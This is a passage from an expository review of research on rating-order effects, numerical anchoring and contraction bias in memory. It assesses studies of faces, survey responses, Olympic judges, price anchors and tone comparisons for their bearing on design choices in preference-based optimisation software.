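Part of this gap probably comes from how the correlations were calculated. If a student rates White faces higher than Chinese faces on average, two White faces in a row tend to get two high ratings, two Chinese faces two low ones, and a mixed pair one of each. This raises the correlation for same-race pairs and lowers it for mixed pairs, even if no rating influences the next. The published figures fit this explanation, because when Kramer and colleagues analysed White pairs and Chinese pairs separately, the correlations were between 0.16 and 0.22, well below the combined 0.31. If differences in average ratings account for the whole excess, the corrected correlation for mixed pairs is also about 0.2, and assimilation persists when race changes. Kramer and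 colleagues simulated the effect of different averages, but only for correlations within one race, where this problem does not arise.

The experiment with alternating faces and ringtones is better evidence that similarity matters, because its regression treated the two kinds of item separately. The previous answer still influenced the next one when the two were about different kinds of item, but only weakly.

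### Series of survey questions

Hitczenko (2013), in *Modeling Anchoring Effects in Sequential Likert Scale Questions*, studied a series of ratings given on one screen in a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. About 3,100 Americans used a five-point Likert scale (a short ordered scale) to rate eight ways of paying, such as cash, cheques and credit cards, on six characteristics, such as cost and security. The survey assigned each person at random to one of six orders, so if one answer influenced the next, the ratings would depend on the order.

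Hitczenko assumed that each answer after the first is a weighted average of the person's true opinion and the previous answer:

$$Y_1 = X_1, \qquad Y_j = w\,X_j + (1-w)\,Y_{j-1}$$

In the model, *X*<sub>j</sub> is the true opinion of item *j* on a continuous scale, and *Y*<sub>j</sub> is the opinion after anchoring, which is then converted into one of the five ratings. The weight on the true opinion is *w*, so a *w* of 1 means no anchoring. The estimates of *w* averaged 0.92, so about 8% of each answer came from the previous one. They ranged from 0.88 for cost to 0.96 for convenience, and for all six characteristics the model fitted significantly better than one without anchoring. Anchoring was strongest for cost and security, which Hitczenko considers the most ambiguous of the six. If vague questions do lead to more anchoring, a question such as "How much do you like this surface?" may be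 especially prone to it.

For cost, about 12% of each answer came from the previous one, which is enough to change a result. People rated cheques directly after cash, which they rated as very cheap to use, and gave cheques an average of 3.86 for cost. The model's estimate of the true average is 3.65. This correction moves cheques from about level with online payments by bank account number to clearly behind them. However, the size of the correction depends heavily on the model, because cheques came directly after cash in all six orders used in the survey.

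The model also has a term for assimilation but none for contrast, and it does not separate the effect of the previous item from that of the previous answer, so 0.08 is best read as a net effect. Between 125 and 150 people per characteristic gave all eight items the same rating, far more than the model predicted. Extreme anchoring or haste could explain these answers, but removing them hardly changed *w*.

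Gehlbach and Barge, in *Anchoring and Adjusting in Questionnaire Responses*, suggest mixing questions on different but related topics to reduce this kind of bias. The experiment with faces and ringtones only partly supports this, since later ratings moved toward earlier ones even when the two items were of unrelated kinds.

### Trained judges

Students and survey respondents have little training in rating and little at stake. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* (Kramer, 2017) examines expert judges instead, using all 3,872 scores from the 2012 and 2016 synchronised diving finals. In each of the eight events, 11 judges scored every dive from 0 to 10 in half-point steps.

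In Kramer's analysis of eight synchronised diving events, each judge's consecutive scores were positively correlated across whole events, by between 0.04 and 0.29. Divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and make more mistakes, so high scores cluster early and low scores late, which can produce a positive correlation without assimilation. When Kramer analysed each round of eight dives separately, the correlations were between −0.19 and −0.36 in six events and zero in the two women's events of 2016. Kramer concludes that judges mark a dive down after a good one and up after a poor one, perhaps because judging synchronisation means looking for differences.

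These numbers are weaker evidence for contrast than they appear. In a very short series, if one score is above the series average, the others must average below it, so even random scores produce a negative correlation between consecutive values. For eight scores this correlation is about −0.14, two thirds of the average of −0.21 across the eight events. The divers also kept the same order in every round, so if a strong pair happened to dive after a weak one, the same real difference in quality recurred each time and would look like contrast. The analysis has no independent measure of how good each dive was, so it cannot separate the judges' bias from the divers' performance or establish whether trained judges are biased.

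Studies of gymnastics are also inconclusive. Kramer reports that Damisch and colleagues found assimilation in scores from the 2004 Olympics, while Rotthoff found no effect of the previous gymnast at the 2009 world championships.

### How far back the effects reach

| Study | Distance examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, faces and ringtones | Up to two ratings back | Earlier answers have an influence at both distances, weaker at two when all the items are of one kind but not when faces and ringtones alternate; contrast comes from the latest item of the same kind |
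| Chang and colleagues, photographs and faces | One item back | Assimilation |
| Kramer and colleagues, faces | Up to three ratings back | Reliable assimilation only from the latest rating |
| Hitczenko, payment survey of 2012 | One answer back, with further carry-over assumed by the model | 8% from the last answer, under 1% from the one before |
| Kramer, diving | One dive back | Negative correlations in six of eight events |

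Effects this short cannot make the first ratings in a session dominate the rest. When Huang and colleagues included the previous two ratings in the regression for faces, the coefficients were 0.18 and 0.07. If the artist's first rating is two points too high, these coefficients imply errors of about 0.36 points in the second rating, 0.20 in the third, 0.06 in the fourth and 0.01 by the sixth.

But the regression could not have detected a lasting anchor. Suppose the first surface makes the artist more generous for the whole session, so that every later rating is a point higher. β<sub>0</sub>, the artist's general level, would include that extra point, so the regression could not distinguish the anchor from a personal habit. Relating each rating to those one, two or three places earlier therefore does not test Brochu and colleagues' claim that early experiences dominate a user's scale.

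Slow drift can look like assimilation. If a rater is one point more generous in the first half of a session than in the second, and the ratings otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5, neighbouring ratings will have a correlation of about 0.10, although none influences the next. Such drift should make ratings two or three places apart correlate almost as strongly as neighbours. Kramer and colleagues found coefficients of at most 0.05 at those distances, so drift is unlikely to explain most of their result.

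One analysis does find an effect over a longer distance. Hitczenko (2017), in *Battery Order Effects on Relative Ratings in Likert Scales*, returned to the payment survey with data from 2012 to 2014. The further apart two items were in the list, the more likely the later one was to get the lower rating. Each order had similar effects from year to year, although mostly different people saw it each time. Respondents seem to have applied a stricter standard as they moved through the list of eight items, but the ratings do not show whether they did so or only answered with less care.

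To test early dominance directly, researchers would give different groups different opening items, then have everyone rate the same items much later in the session. Huang et al. and Kramer et al. gave each participant a new random order, which works for studying neighbouring ratings but leaves no groups with a shared opening to compare. The payment survey did have such groups, but each list ended after eight items.

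## Experiments on numerical anchors and how long they last

In experiments on numerical anchors, researchers give people different numbers at random, ask everyone to judge the same item, and in some studies ask again weeks later. In the best-known experiment, from 1974, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They first spun a wheel of fortune and asked whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments* (Yoon and Fong, 2019) gives the median estimates as 25% for people who saw a 10 and 45% for people who saw a 65. In many later experiments, researchers also asked a higher-or-lower question about some number before asking for an estimate.

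### Where an anchor might act

Researchers still disagree about why anchoring happens. The explanation matters for pairwise comparison because an anchor could change either the number a person gives or their impression of the item.

Suppose someone asks the artist whether surface A deserves more or less than a 3, and then asks for a rating. Tversky and Kahneman explained the anchor's effect as *insufficient adjustment*, meaning that people start from the anchor and move away from it only until they reach a plausible value. If the artist thinks anything from 5 to 7 is fair, they would stop at 5 after starting from 3, and at 7 after starting from 9.

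In 2012, Frederick and Mochon proposed a different explanation, *scale distortion*, in which the anchor changes what the numbers seem to mean. After the artist has thought about a 3, a 6 seems high, so the artist gives a 5 to a surface that would otherwise have got a 6, even though it looks just as good as before. In the rating equation, the anchor changes the level *a*(*t*) or the stretch *b*(*t*) but not the utility *u*(*x*).

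A third explanation, *selective accessibility*, is that the anchor changes the impression itself. To decide whether A deserves a 3, the artist looks for reasons why it might, such as a muddy patch of colour. Those faults then come to mind more easily, and the surface looks worse. Chapman and Johnson (1999) proposed a similar account, in which an anchor draws attention to the features the item shares with it and away from those that differ. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe an experiment on German cars that supports selective accessibility. People first considered whether the average price was above or below a given number, either 40,000 or 20,000 marks. After the high number they responded faster to words like "Mercedes" than to words like "Golf", and after the low number they did the opposite.

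Suppose the program instead asks the artist to choose between A and B. Insufficient adjustment and scale distortion both predict that the anchor has no effect on the choice, because the artist has no number to adjust and doesn't use the distorted scale. Selective accessibility predicts an effect, because the artist has A's faults in mind but not B's. If A's utility is 1 higher than B's and having the faults in mind lowers it by 1, the chance of choosing A falls from 73% to 50%.

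### Estimates on the same scale

Frederick and Mochon tested scale distortion by having people make two estimates in a row, without a higher-or-lower question. Harris and Speekenbrink (2016) describe one of these experiments in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*. People who first estimated a blue whale's weight in pounds gave higher estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds than people who estimated only the giraffe's weight. Estimating the whale's weight in tons first did not affect estimates of the giraffe's weight.

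Both groups had just thought about a whale, so if that made a giraffe seem heavier, the effect should have appeared with either unit. It appeared only when people had just used a large number of pounds. This favours pairwise comparison, because distorting a scale should not affect someone who answers without using it.

Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2019), in *Variations on anchoring*, ran a broader version with 388 participants in Prague and analysed 21 scales, such as weight, speed and temperature. For example, participants might estimate the weight of a fox or an elephant, and then of a donkey. Their final estimates were 0.25 standard deviations higher after the larger object than after the smaller one. When participants estimated both a larger and a smaller object first, the two anchors largely offset each other. The more recent anchor seemed to have more effect, but the difference could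 be chance (p = 0.09).

Other participants said only whether an elephant weighs more or less than a donkey, without giving a number for the elephant, and then estimated the donkey's weight. Estimates made after comparison with a larger object differed from those made after comparison with a smaller one by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. A small effect is still possible, but one as large as 0.25 is not. Bahník and colleagues conclude that scale distortion fits their results best, but add that selective accessibility could still hold with some changes, because people may compare two objects differently from how they compare an object with a number. For preference-based optimisation, the result suggests that clicking on a preferred option does not by itself create a numerical anchor.

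Giving a numerical estimate can affect a later comparison. When the first object was the larger one, participants who had just estimated it had about 70% lower odds of correctly saying it was larger than participants who had given no number. The effect did not appear when the first object was the smaller one. Perhaps some participants underestimated the larger object and then relied on that figure when they compared the two. An artist who rates surfaces before choosing between them could do the same, which is a reason not to mix ratings and choices in one session.

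### Anchors that stay with one item

Harris and Speekenbrink repeated the giraffe experiment with an elephant as the first animal. Some of their 835 online participants also said whether a giraffe weighs more or less than an elephant before they estimated the giraffe's weight.

| Before estimating the giraffe | Average estimate (pounds) |
|---|---|
| No earlier question | 1,131 |
| Estimated the elephant in pounds | 1,488 |
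| Estimated the elephant in tons | 1,065 |
| Estimated the elephant in pounds, then compared the animals | 1,593 |
| Estimated the elephant in tons, then compared the animals | 1,588 |

The results match those of Frederick and Mochon without the comparison, but the unit made no difference when the comparison was included. Harris and Speekenbrink accept that the second result does not rule out scale distortion, because participants may have converted tons into pounds to compare the animals.

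Harris and Speekenbrink therefore ran a second experiment in which such a conversion was hardly possible. Participants estimated a wolf's weight, said whether a giraffe weighs more or less than a wolf, and then estimated the giraffe's height. Their average estimate was 16.5 feet, compared with 19.8 feet among people who had answered no question about weight. Harris and Speekenbrink suggest that considering whether a giraffe could be as light as a wolf makes people imagine a smaller giraffe.

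Their third experiment casts doubt on this. A random weight just above 100 pounds again lowered the average height estimate, from 17.1 feet to 15.3. A random weight just above 4,000 pounds should have raised it, but the average was 15.7 feet. The 0.4-foot difference between the two weight groups is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.6 feet based on the published figures, so there is no sign that the size of the number mattered. Perhaps any question about a giraffe's weight leads people to give lower heights. That could also explain the result with the wolf, because the control group in that experiment was not asked about weight.

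*Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) provides stronger evidence against a pure scale account. For each of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower and a football field, 512 participants drew a random number from 1 to 1,000 on a simulated slot machine and said whether the object's height or length in metres was larger or smaller than that number. They estimated the heights and lengths only after all 13 comparisons, in the same order, so twelve other questions in metres came between each number and its estimate. If an anchor distorts the scale only until the next number appears, its effect should have disappeared.

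Estimates rose by about 23 metres for every 100 metres in the object's own random number, but by only about 3.5 metres for every 100 metres in the previous estimate. The random number for the previous object had no clear effect. Each anchor therefore mainly affected the estimate for its own object. Pairwise comparison does not cancel a bias that affects only one item.

But that does not mean the anchors would have changed a choice. Bahník notes that participants may have remembered the random number, or an estimate they formed during the higher-or-lower question. Someone who remembers "about 600 metres" for the Eiffel Tower will repeat the error when asked for a height, but may still picture two towers correctly when asked which is taller. These questions also have correct answers, unlike a question about the artist's taste.

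### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) studied how anchors affect what people would pay. In the experiment that later researchers have repeated most closely, 55 MBA students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. For each of six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates, they said whether they would buy it at that price and then gave the most they would pay.

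For a chosen student and product, the researchers could draw a price at random, and the student had to buy the product at that price if it was below the maximum they had said they would pay. Because the student paid the drawn price rather than the stated maximum, stating a false maximum could only lead to a worse outcome.

Yoon and colleagues report correlations of 0.32 to 0.52 between the digits and the maximum prices. Students whose digits were in the highest fifth would pay 2.2 to 3.5 times as much as those in the lowest fifth. But the students' prices still reflected obvious differences in quality and quantity. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. They warn that the orderly pattern can create the illusion of stable underlying preferences.

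The same pattern, in which anchors change prices but not their order, is encouraging for someone who only needs to know which product a person prefers. It appears clearly in a similar experiment by Yoon and colleagues with 116 students, who saw dinner vouchers among the products. Students with numbers below 20 would pay an average of $28 for a fancy dinner and $20 for a normal one, while those with numbers of 79 or more would pay $51 and $36. In all five groups, the average price was higher for the fancy dinner than for the normal one, and higher for the keyboard than for the mouse. Both orders also held in all five groups of a second experiment.

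These pairs are easy cases, though, because most people would rather have the fancy dinner. The keyboard and the fancy dinner were closer in price, and their order varied from group to group. In the first experiment, students with the lowest numbers valued the keyboard more than the dinner, while those with the highest numbers valued the dinner more. In the second experiment the pattern reversed, so the changes are probably due to chance. But with only about 20 students per group, the averages cannot show whether anchors affect close choices, which matter here because a search for the artist's favourite surface ends with them.

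The procedure also makes a stable order more likely, because each student had one number for all six products, which acts much like a change in the level of the scale. In a third experiment, Yoon and colleagues drew a separate random number for each product. The prices given by the 194 students in the analysis rose by 26 cents for each extra dollar in the number. At that rate, a student who valued two products equally would price them $13 apart if one number were $50 higher than the other. If the student then had to choose between the two, scale distortion predicts no preference, while selective accessibility predicts a preference for the product with the higher number. The students gave only prices, so the experiment cannot show which prediction is correct.

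Replacing a stated price with a choice does not remove anchoring if money is still one of the options. Yoon and colleagues report that Sugden, Zheng and Zizzo (2013) used a series of two-way choices to find the prices at which people would buy or sell products. Anchors still had an effect, and it was stronger for selling. Scale distortion can explain why the effect remained, because a person who chooses between a mug and $8 still has to judge how much $8 is. Most of the choices in Peterson and Brown's experiment also included a sum of money. The artist's choices between two surfaces don't involve a number.

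*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, describes three studies in which some people did not know whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it. If the artist has no settled view of a surface, neither a rating nor a comparison can reveal one, and whatever the artist happens to have in mind may decide the answer.

### How well the effect on prices replicates

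Later researchers did not always find coherent arbitrariness. Bergman and colleagues found significant anchoring for five of six products in Sweden in 2010. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found it for none of the six products they tested in the United States in 2012, using a procedure close to that of the original experiment. Yoon and colleagues compared these results with those of their own three experiments.

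| Study | Participants | Correlation between anchor and price | Average price in the highest fifth of anchors, relative to the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 55 | 0.32 to 0.52 | 2.2 to 3.5 |
| Bergman and colleagues | 116 | Significant for five of six products | 2.1 and 2.7 for two products |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 78 | Not significant for any product | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Yoon and colleagues, first experiment | 116 | 0.12 to 0.41 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
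| Yoon and colleagues, second experiment | 82 | 0.13 to 0.46 | 1.3 to 2.2 |

In their meta-analysis, the average correlation is 0.27, so the random number accounts for about 7% of the variation in what people would pay for a product. They found no sign that selective publication had produced the effect, which looks real but smaller than in the original experiment. Field experiments with real payments have found weak effects or none. In 2014, Maniadis, Tufano and List failed to replicate another experiment by Ariely and colleagues, on payment for unpleasant experiences.

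The obvious differences in procedure do not explain the mixed results. In the experiments by Yoon and colleagues, anchoring did not clearly depend on whether the number came from a social security number or a deck of cards, whether students took part in class or in a laboratory, or whether they thought they were doing a class exercise or an experiment. But Ioannidis (2023) found in an online experiment that anchoring depended on how informative people thought the number was.

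The strength of anchoring seems to depend on the range of plausible prices. In the first experiment by Yoon and colleagues, $25 was more than 91% of the students would pay for the chocolates, and $75 was more than 99% would pay, so most of the random numbers were implausibly high. For the keyboard, $25 was more than only 24% would pay, and $75 was more than 91% would pay. The model that Yoon and colleagues fitted to the combined data implies that each standard deviation of the anchor had an effect of about 0.12 standard deviations for the chocolates and 0.30 for the keyboard.

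Yoon and colleagues take this as evidence that scale distortion is not the main cause of anchoring on prices, since the numbers ranged from 0 to 99 for every product. Under both insufficient adjustment and selective accessibility, two absurdly high numbers should have similar effects. The evidence is indirect because the products differ in more than their plausible prices. The range of numbers also explains only a small part of why Fudenberg and colleagues found no effect.

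### What remains after days and weeks

A distortion of the scale should not last long, because people see many prices in a week and each new one should displace the effect of the last. If an anchor still affects someone's judgement after a week, it has probably changed something they remember about the item.

Mussweiler showed in 2001 that an anchor can still affect answers to general knowledge questions after a week. Yoon and Fong combine this with a 2008 study by Blankenship and colleagues. The effect lasted whether or not people had given an estimate on the first day, but not if they had been under mental load when they first considered the anchor. The lasting part of the effect therefore seems to depend on thinking about the item with the number in mind, as selective accessibility would predict.

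Yoon and Fong tested whether the effect on prices also lasts. In the first of their three main experiments, 150 students said whether they would buy each of six products at a random price between $0 and $99, and then stated the most they would pay. Each extra dollar in the random price raised the stated maximum by 24 cents that day and by 12 cents in a final session four or eight weeks later. The effect fell from 31 to 12 cents in a week in an online experiment with 628 people, and from 33 to 14 cents in another with 362. It roughly halved in the first week, then changed little among the students, who were tested after one, four and eight weeks.

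One explanation is that people repeated their earlier price. To test this, Yoon and Fong asked about half of the people in the larger online experiment only the yes-or-no question on the first day, and not their maximum price. When these people first stated their prices a week later, the random price influenced them about as much as it did the others. It still had an effect of 16 cents per dollar when they answered again after another week. They may still have remembered their yes-or-no answer, but people whose later prices contradicted that answer showed, if anything, more anchoring.

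Remembering the random price does not seem to explain the effect either. Only 41 of 146 students could recall it exactly in the final session, and the effect was not clearly weaker among the others. Real payments made no noticeable difference, although each participant had only a 3% chance of having to buy something.

Yoon and Fong suggest that the immediate effect of an anchor combines a temporary distortion of the answer with a lasting change in how people value the product. If so, a comparison without numbers should avoid the temporary distortion. It might also avoid the lasting change if people remember only a price or a verdict such as "not worth $20", but it would not if they actually like the product more or less than before.

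The smaller online experiment also included a control group that saw no random price. The table shows how far the other groups' average prices were from the control group's. A random price counts as low if it was below what 75% of the control group would pay for the product, and as high if it was above what 75% of them would pay.

| Random price | Difference on the first day | Difference a week later |
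|---|---|---|
| Low | −$18.47 | −$13.30 |
| Middle | −$6.50 | −$6.95 |
| High | +$5.27 | −$0.31 |

Yoon and Fong conclude that low anchors cause most of the lasting effect, because a week later people who saw high anchors would pay about as much as people who saw no anchor. But a middle price lowered valuations by about $7 on both days, when it should have had little effect in either direction. Perhaps being asked to buy at any given price makes people less willing to pay. If the middle group is the baseline instead, low anchors lowered valuations by about $12 on the first day and $6 a week later, and high anchors raised them by about $12 and $7. On this reading, low and high anchors had about equally strong effects, and both effects roughly halved within a week.

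Yoon and Fong favour an explanation called imprinting, which MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes as the idea that preferences are malleable until a person makes a first decision and largely fixed afterwards. This fits the stability of the effect after the first week, but it doesn't fit well with the loss of half the effect during that week. In these experiments the first decision was always about a price. If imprinting also happens when people choose between two items, the artist's first few clicks could shape a preference that the program then treats as one the artist already had.

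## Experiments on whether earlier items bias a comparison

An artist who clicks on the better of two surfaces doesn't give a number, so a numerical anchor has little to influence. Earlier surfaces could still bias the choice. If the program shows the two surfaces one after the other, the artist compares the second with a memory of the first, and that memory may shift towards other surfaces the artist has seen. The best-controlled experiments on this effect test perception, where researchers can measure the items and know which answer is right.

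### Comparing a tone with a memory

In the two-tone task, a person hears two short tones in sequence and says which was higher. Raviv, Ahissar and Loewenstein (2012), in *How Recent History Affects Perception*, point out that psychologists introduced such forced choices to eliminate biases in perception and response. Designers of preference software turned to comparison for a similar reason.

A strong bias remains, however. Contraction bias shifts the remembered first tone towards the average of earlier tones. In its simplest form,

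$$\text{remembered first item} = (1-w)\,x_1 + w\,m$$

Here *x*<sub>1</sub> is the true value of the first item, *m* is the average of the earlier items, and *w* is the weight of that average in memory. Suppose the artist has seen surfaces with an average utility of 8. The program then shows a surface with a utility of 4, removes it, and shows one with a utility of 5. If *w* is 0.3, the artist remembers the first surface as 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2 and prefers it to the second, although the second is better by 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of choosing the better surface falls from 73% to 45%.

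The same bias helps if the better surface comes first, because the artist then remembers it as 5.9 and compares it with a 4. This raises the chance of a correct choice to 87%. Averaged over both orders, the artist picks the better surface about 66% of the time. If a pair is shown in both orders, the better surface therefore wins on average, though the difference between the two surfaces looks smaller than it is.

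The first item gains if it is worse than the average of earlier items, and loses if it is better. In a successful search, later surfaces are mostly better than earlier ones, so the bias should favour the surface the artist sees second.

### Why memory might shift towards the average

In 1910, the psychologist Harry Hollingworth showed people square cards and asked them to pick cards of the same size from memory. They picked cards that were too large after seeing small ones and too small after seeing large ones. *Bayesian Inference Underlies the Contraction Bias in Delayed Comparison Tasks* (Ashourian and Loewenstein, 2011) explains this as a sensible use of uncertain information. A person who vaguely remembers a very small card should suspect that the memory is partly wrong, because most of the cards were larger. Moving the estimate towards the average makes it more accurate in the long run,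 even though it causes errors on particular pairs.

This account also gives a value for *w*. Loewenstein, Raviv and Ahissar (2021), in *Dissecting the Roles of Supervised and Unsupervised Learning in Perceptual Discrimination Judgments*, work out the best strategy for someone who perceives the second item exactly but remembers the first with an error. If the items follow a bell curve, their result amounts to

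$$w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \Sigma^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the memory error and Σ is that of the items themselves. A *w* of 0.3 is right if the memory error is about two thirds as large as the spread of the items. With a perfect memory, *w* is 0 and the bias disappears. Someone who has completely forgotten the first item has a *w* of 1 and can only ask whether the second is above or below average.

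Ashourian and Loewenstein tested the idea on 19 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each student saw a horizontal bar for a second, then a blank screen for a second, then another bar, and said which bar was longer. The two bars were the same length in about half of the 400 to 600 trials, but the students did not know this. In the group that saw bars of 150 to 600 pixels, students called the first bar longer in about 60% of the equal-length trials when the bars were shortest, and in 28% when they were longest.

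The other group saw bars of 50 to 200 pixels and showed a similar bias, centred on the shorter range. A bar of 175 pixels is long in this range but short in the first group's, so the bias depends on the other bars in the session, not on a bar's absolute length.

If the bias comes from uncertainty, a worse memory should increase it. In another experiment, half of the trials included a distraction between the two bars, in which four colours flashed on the screen and the students had to recall one of them. For equal bars, the share of "first bar longer" answers fell from the shortest bars to the longest by 19 percentage points without the distraction and by 63 points with it. The students did not know in advance which trials would include the colours, so the extra bias must have entered after they had memorised the first bar. An interruption between two surfaces could affect the artist in the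 same way.

The students were also slightly biased towards calling the second bar longer, whatever its length. When the bars were equal, the two groups called the first one longer in only 41% and 46% of trials. Ashourian and Loewenstein treat this as a separate order effect that their account does not explain, and they subtract it before fitting their model.

### How much recent tones count

Raviv and colleagues measured the bias for tones in 150 people, most of whom completed two blocks of 80 trials. The tones were roughly 800 to 1,200 hertz, lasted a twentieth of a second each, and came about a second apart. After each answer, a smiling or sad face showed participants whether they were right. The computer adjusted the difference in frequency between the tones so that participants would answer correctly about 79% of the time.

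Participants were right 88% of the time when contraction pushed them towards the correct answer, and 62% to 63% of the time when it pushed them away from it. In one pair of conditions with the same gap between the tones, they were right 92% of the time with the bias in their favour and 51% with it against them. The typical participant could reliably hear a frequency difference of about 4% when the bias helped, but needed a difference of 27% when it worked against them. Less skilled listeners with the bias in their favour did better than more skilled listeners with it against them.

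The range of tones stayed the same throughout, so in the basic Bayesian account every earlier tone should count equally towards the average. In the 16,380 trials that Raviv and colleagues analysed, recent tones counted for more, and the influence of a tone faded within several trials. They therefore proposed a simpler mechanism, in which a person keeps a single running memory and updates it with the first tone of each trial. Leaving out random error, the value in memory at trial *t* is

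$$M_t = (1-w)\,x_{1,t} + w\,M_{t-1}$$

If *w* is again 0.3, the current first tone contributes 70% of what the person remembers. The first tones from one, two and three trials earlier contribute 21%, 6% and about 2%. The formula leaves out the second tones of earlier trials because including them did not improve the predictions.

This mechanism and the full Bayesian account fitted the overall pattern of errors about equally well. The evidence for the running memory is that the influence of individual tones fades. If surfaces behave like tones, contraction means that the last few pairs seen influence a comparison, while the opening pairs of a session quickly lose their influence. Brochu and colleagues describe a different problem, in which early experiences dominate.

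### When the bias does harm

A habit that usually helps might disappear when it starts to cause mistakes. In a second experiment, Raviv and colleagues gave 60 other people six blocks of 80 trials each. They arranged the tones so that in some blocks contraction pointed to the right answer in about nine out of ten of the trials where it mattered, and in other blocks it pointed to the wrong answer about as often.

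The bias persisted, and participants could hear a difference of about 4% in the helpful blocks but needed 14% in the harmful ones. Simulations of the running memory gave a similar threshold for the harmful blocks, 13%, which fell to 9% when the simulated listeners ignored earlier tones completely. Participants could have improved as much by doing the same. Despite feedback after every trial, they did not adapt within a block, perhaps because 80 trials were too few.

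In the helpful blocks, participants were right in 44.5% of the rare trials in which contraction worked against them, which is worse than guessing. The bias had reversed some of their answers, as in the example of the artist who prefers a 4 to a 5.

Loewenstein and colleagues then tried to change the bias through feedback. They recruited 200 people online, excluded 30 who did little better than chance, and gave each person 220 trials. In a quarter of the trials the two tones were identical, so the researchers could reward either answer without contradicting the facts. For some groups, they rewarded either "the first was higher" or "the second was higher" in 90% of these trials, and participants began to favour the rewarded answer within 40 trials. For other groups, they rewarded answers that either agreed or disagreed with the contraction bias, and its size hardly changed.

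A simulated learner that made the best use of the same feedback changed both habits, so the feedback contained enough information to reduce the bias. People seem able to correct a preference for one answer but not the way their memory combines tones.

### An order effect that changes direction

Contraction can look like a simple preference for one position. In *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception*, Raviv, Lieder and colleagues (2014) ran two versions of the task in which one of the two tones was always 1,000 hertz. This tone came first or second at random, and participants completed one or two blocks of 80 trials.

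| The other tone | Participants | Correct when the repeated tone came first | Correct when it came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher or lower than 1,000 hertz | 152 | 84.4% | 76.2% |
| Always higher than 1,000 hertz | 49 | 75.5% | 83.9% |

Contraction can explain both rows, but a general advantage for one position cannot. When the other tone can be higher or lower, the running memory stays close to 1,000 hertz, the frequency of the repeated tone. If the repeated tone comes first, contraction hardly changes how the listener remembers it, so the comparison gets no harder. If a tone of 1,040 hertz comes first and *w* is 0.3, the listener remembers it as 1,028 hertz, and the gap to the repeated tone shrinks from 40 hertz to 28.

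When the other tone is always higher, the running memory rises, say to 1,030 hertz. If the repeated 1,000-hertz tone comes first, the listener remembers it as 1,009, only 11 below a second tone of 1,020. If the 1,020-hertz tone comes first, the listener remembers it as 1,023, so the gap grows from 20 to 23. Close pairs are therefore easier to tell apart when the repeated tone comes second.

Raviv and colleagues checked this using their 2012 estimate of the influence of earlier tones, so they had to fit only the amount of noise for each block. The simulated answers closely matched the real ones. An alternative model with a constant preference for "first" or "second" fitted worse in 80% of the blocks in which the other tone was always higher, and in 70% of the other blocks. The α in Davidson and Beaver's formula is also a constant, so it cannot represent an order effect that depends on which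 items the person has just encountered.

They also considered whether participants tended to repeat their last answer. In the 2012 data, participants were right 79.3% of the time when the correct answer was the same as in the previous trial and 78.5% when it was different, a difference that could be due to chance. In the experiments on ratings, by contrast, each answer pulled the next one towards it. Comparing tones seems to avoid the effect of the previous answer but not the effect of the previous items.

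The repeated tone resembles an incumbent that appears in every round. Raviv and colleagues report that other experiments found the best performance when the repeated tone always came first. This is a reason to present the incumbent first if a program has to present options one at a time, although it is then hard to separate the effect of position from a preference for the incumbent.

### Averaging or replacement

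Boboeva, Pezzotta and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying network model links recency and central tendency biases in working memory*, propose that a remembered item usually keeps its value but is sometimes replaced by an item from a recent trial. Over many trials, these replacements produce the same average shift as if each memory had slid towards an average. For example, if an item with a value of 4 is replaced 30% of the time by earlier items that average 8, the average remembered value is 5.2, the same as if every memory had moved 30% of the way from 4 to 8.

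The two accounts differ in whether repeating a single pair would correct the artist's mistake. Under pure averaging, the artist remembers the 4 as a 5.2 every time and, apart from random error, always chooses wrongly against a 5, so repetition wouldn't help as long as the earlier surfaces averaged 8. With replacement, the artist usually remembers the 4 correctly and chooses wrongly at most 30% of the time, so repeating the pair would reveal the better surface.

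Boboeva and colleagues had 34 people listen to two sounds, 2, 4 or 6 seconds apart, and choose the louder one. The loudness levels had a skewed distribution for one group and clustered at the two extremes for the other. In both groups, when the first sound was louder than the second, accuracy fell steadily as the first sound's loudness increased. The replacement account predicts this for any distribution, because as the first sound gets louder, more sounds are quieter than it and could take its place, changing the answer. The Bayesian model predicts a different pattern for the clustered sounds and fitted the answers less well.

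Participants were right about 75% of the time even though the fitted replacement rate was about 55%, because many replacements do not change the answer. At that replacement rate, participants could still be wrong more often than right on the most extreme pairs, and repeating those comparisons would not help.

Both the contraction bias and the influence of the previous trial were larger after a 6-second delay between the two items than after a 2-second delay. Both were smaller when the participant had paused for more than 3 seconds before the trial. The evidence from pauses is weaker because participants chose how long to pause, and someone who pauses may also be concentrating harder. The results suggest that a program presenting options one at a time should leave a short gap within each pair and a longer one between pairs.

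### Two items in view at once

If the artist can look back and forth between two surfaces, neither is a distant memory. Suppose contraction nevertheless affects both equally. The difference between them is then

$$[(1-w)\,x_1 + w\,m] - [(1-w)\,x_2 + w\,m] = (1-w)(x_1 - x_2)$$

The average of earlier items cancels out of a comparison when it has the same weight in both judgements. Surfaces of 4 and 5 become 5.2 and 5.9, so they seem closer together but keep their order. Ashourian and Loewenstein's model predicts no bias between two identical bars when a person is equally unsure of both, but Ashourian and Loewenstein did not test bars that appear together.

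Putting two items on one screen achieves this only if people can take them in almost at once. Two still images probably meet this condition, but two hearing-aid settings or two pieces of music cannot, because people have to hear one after the other. Two long chatbot answers are an intermediate case, since both stay on the screen, but by the end of the second the reader may be relying on memory of the first.

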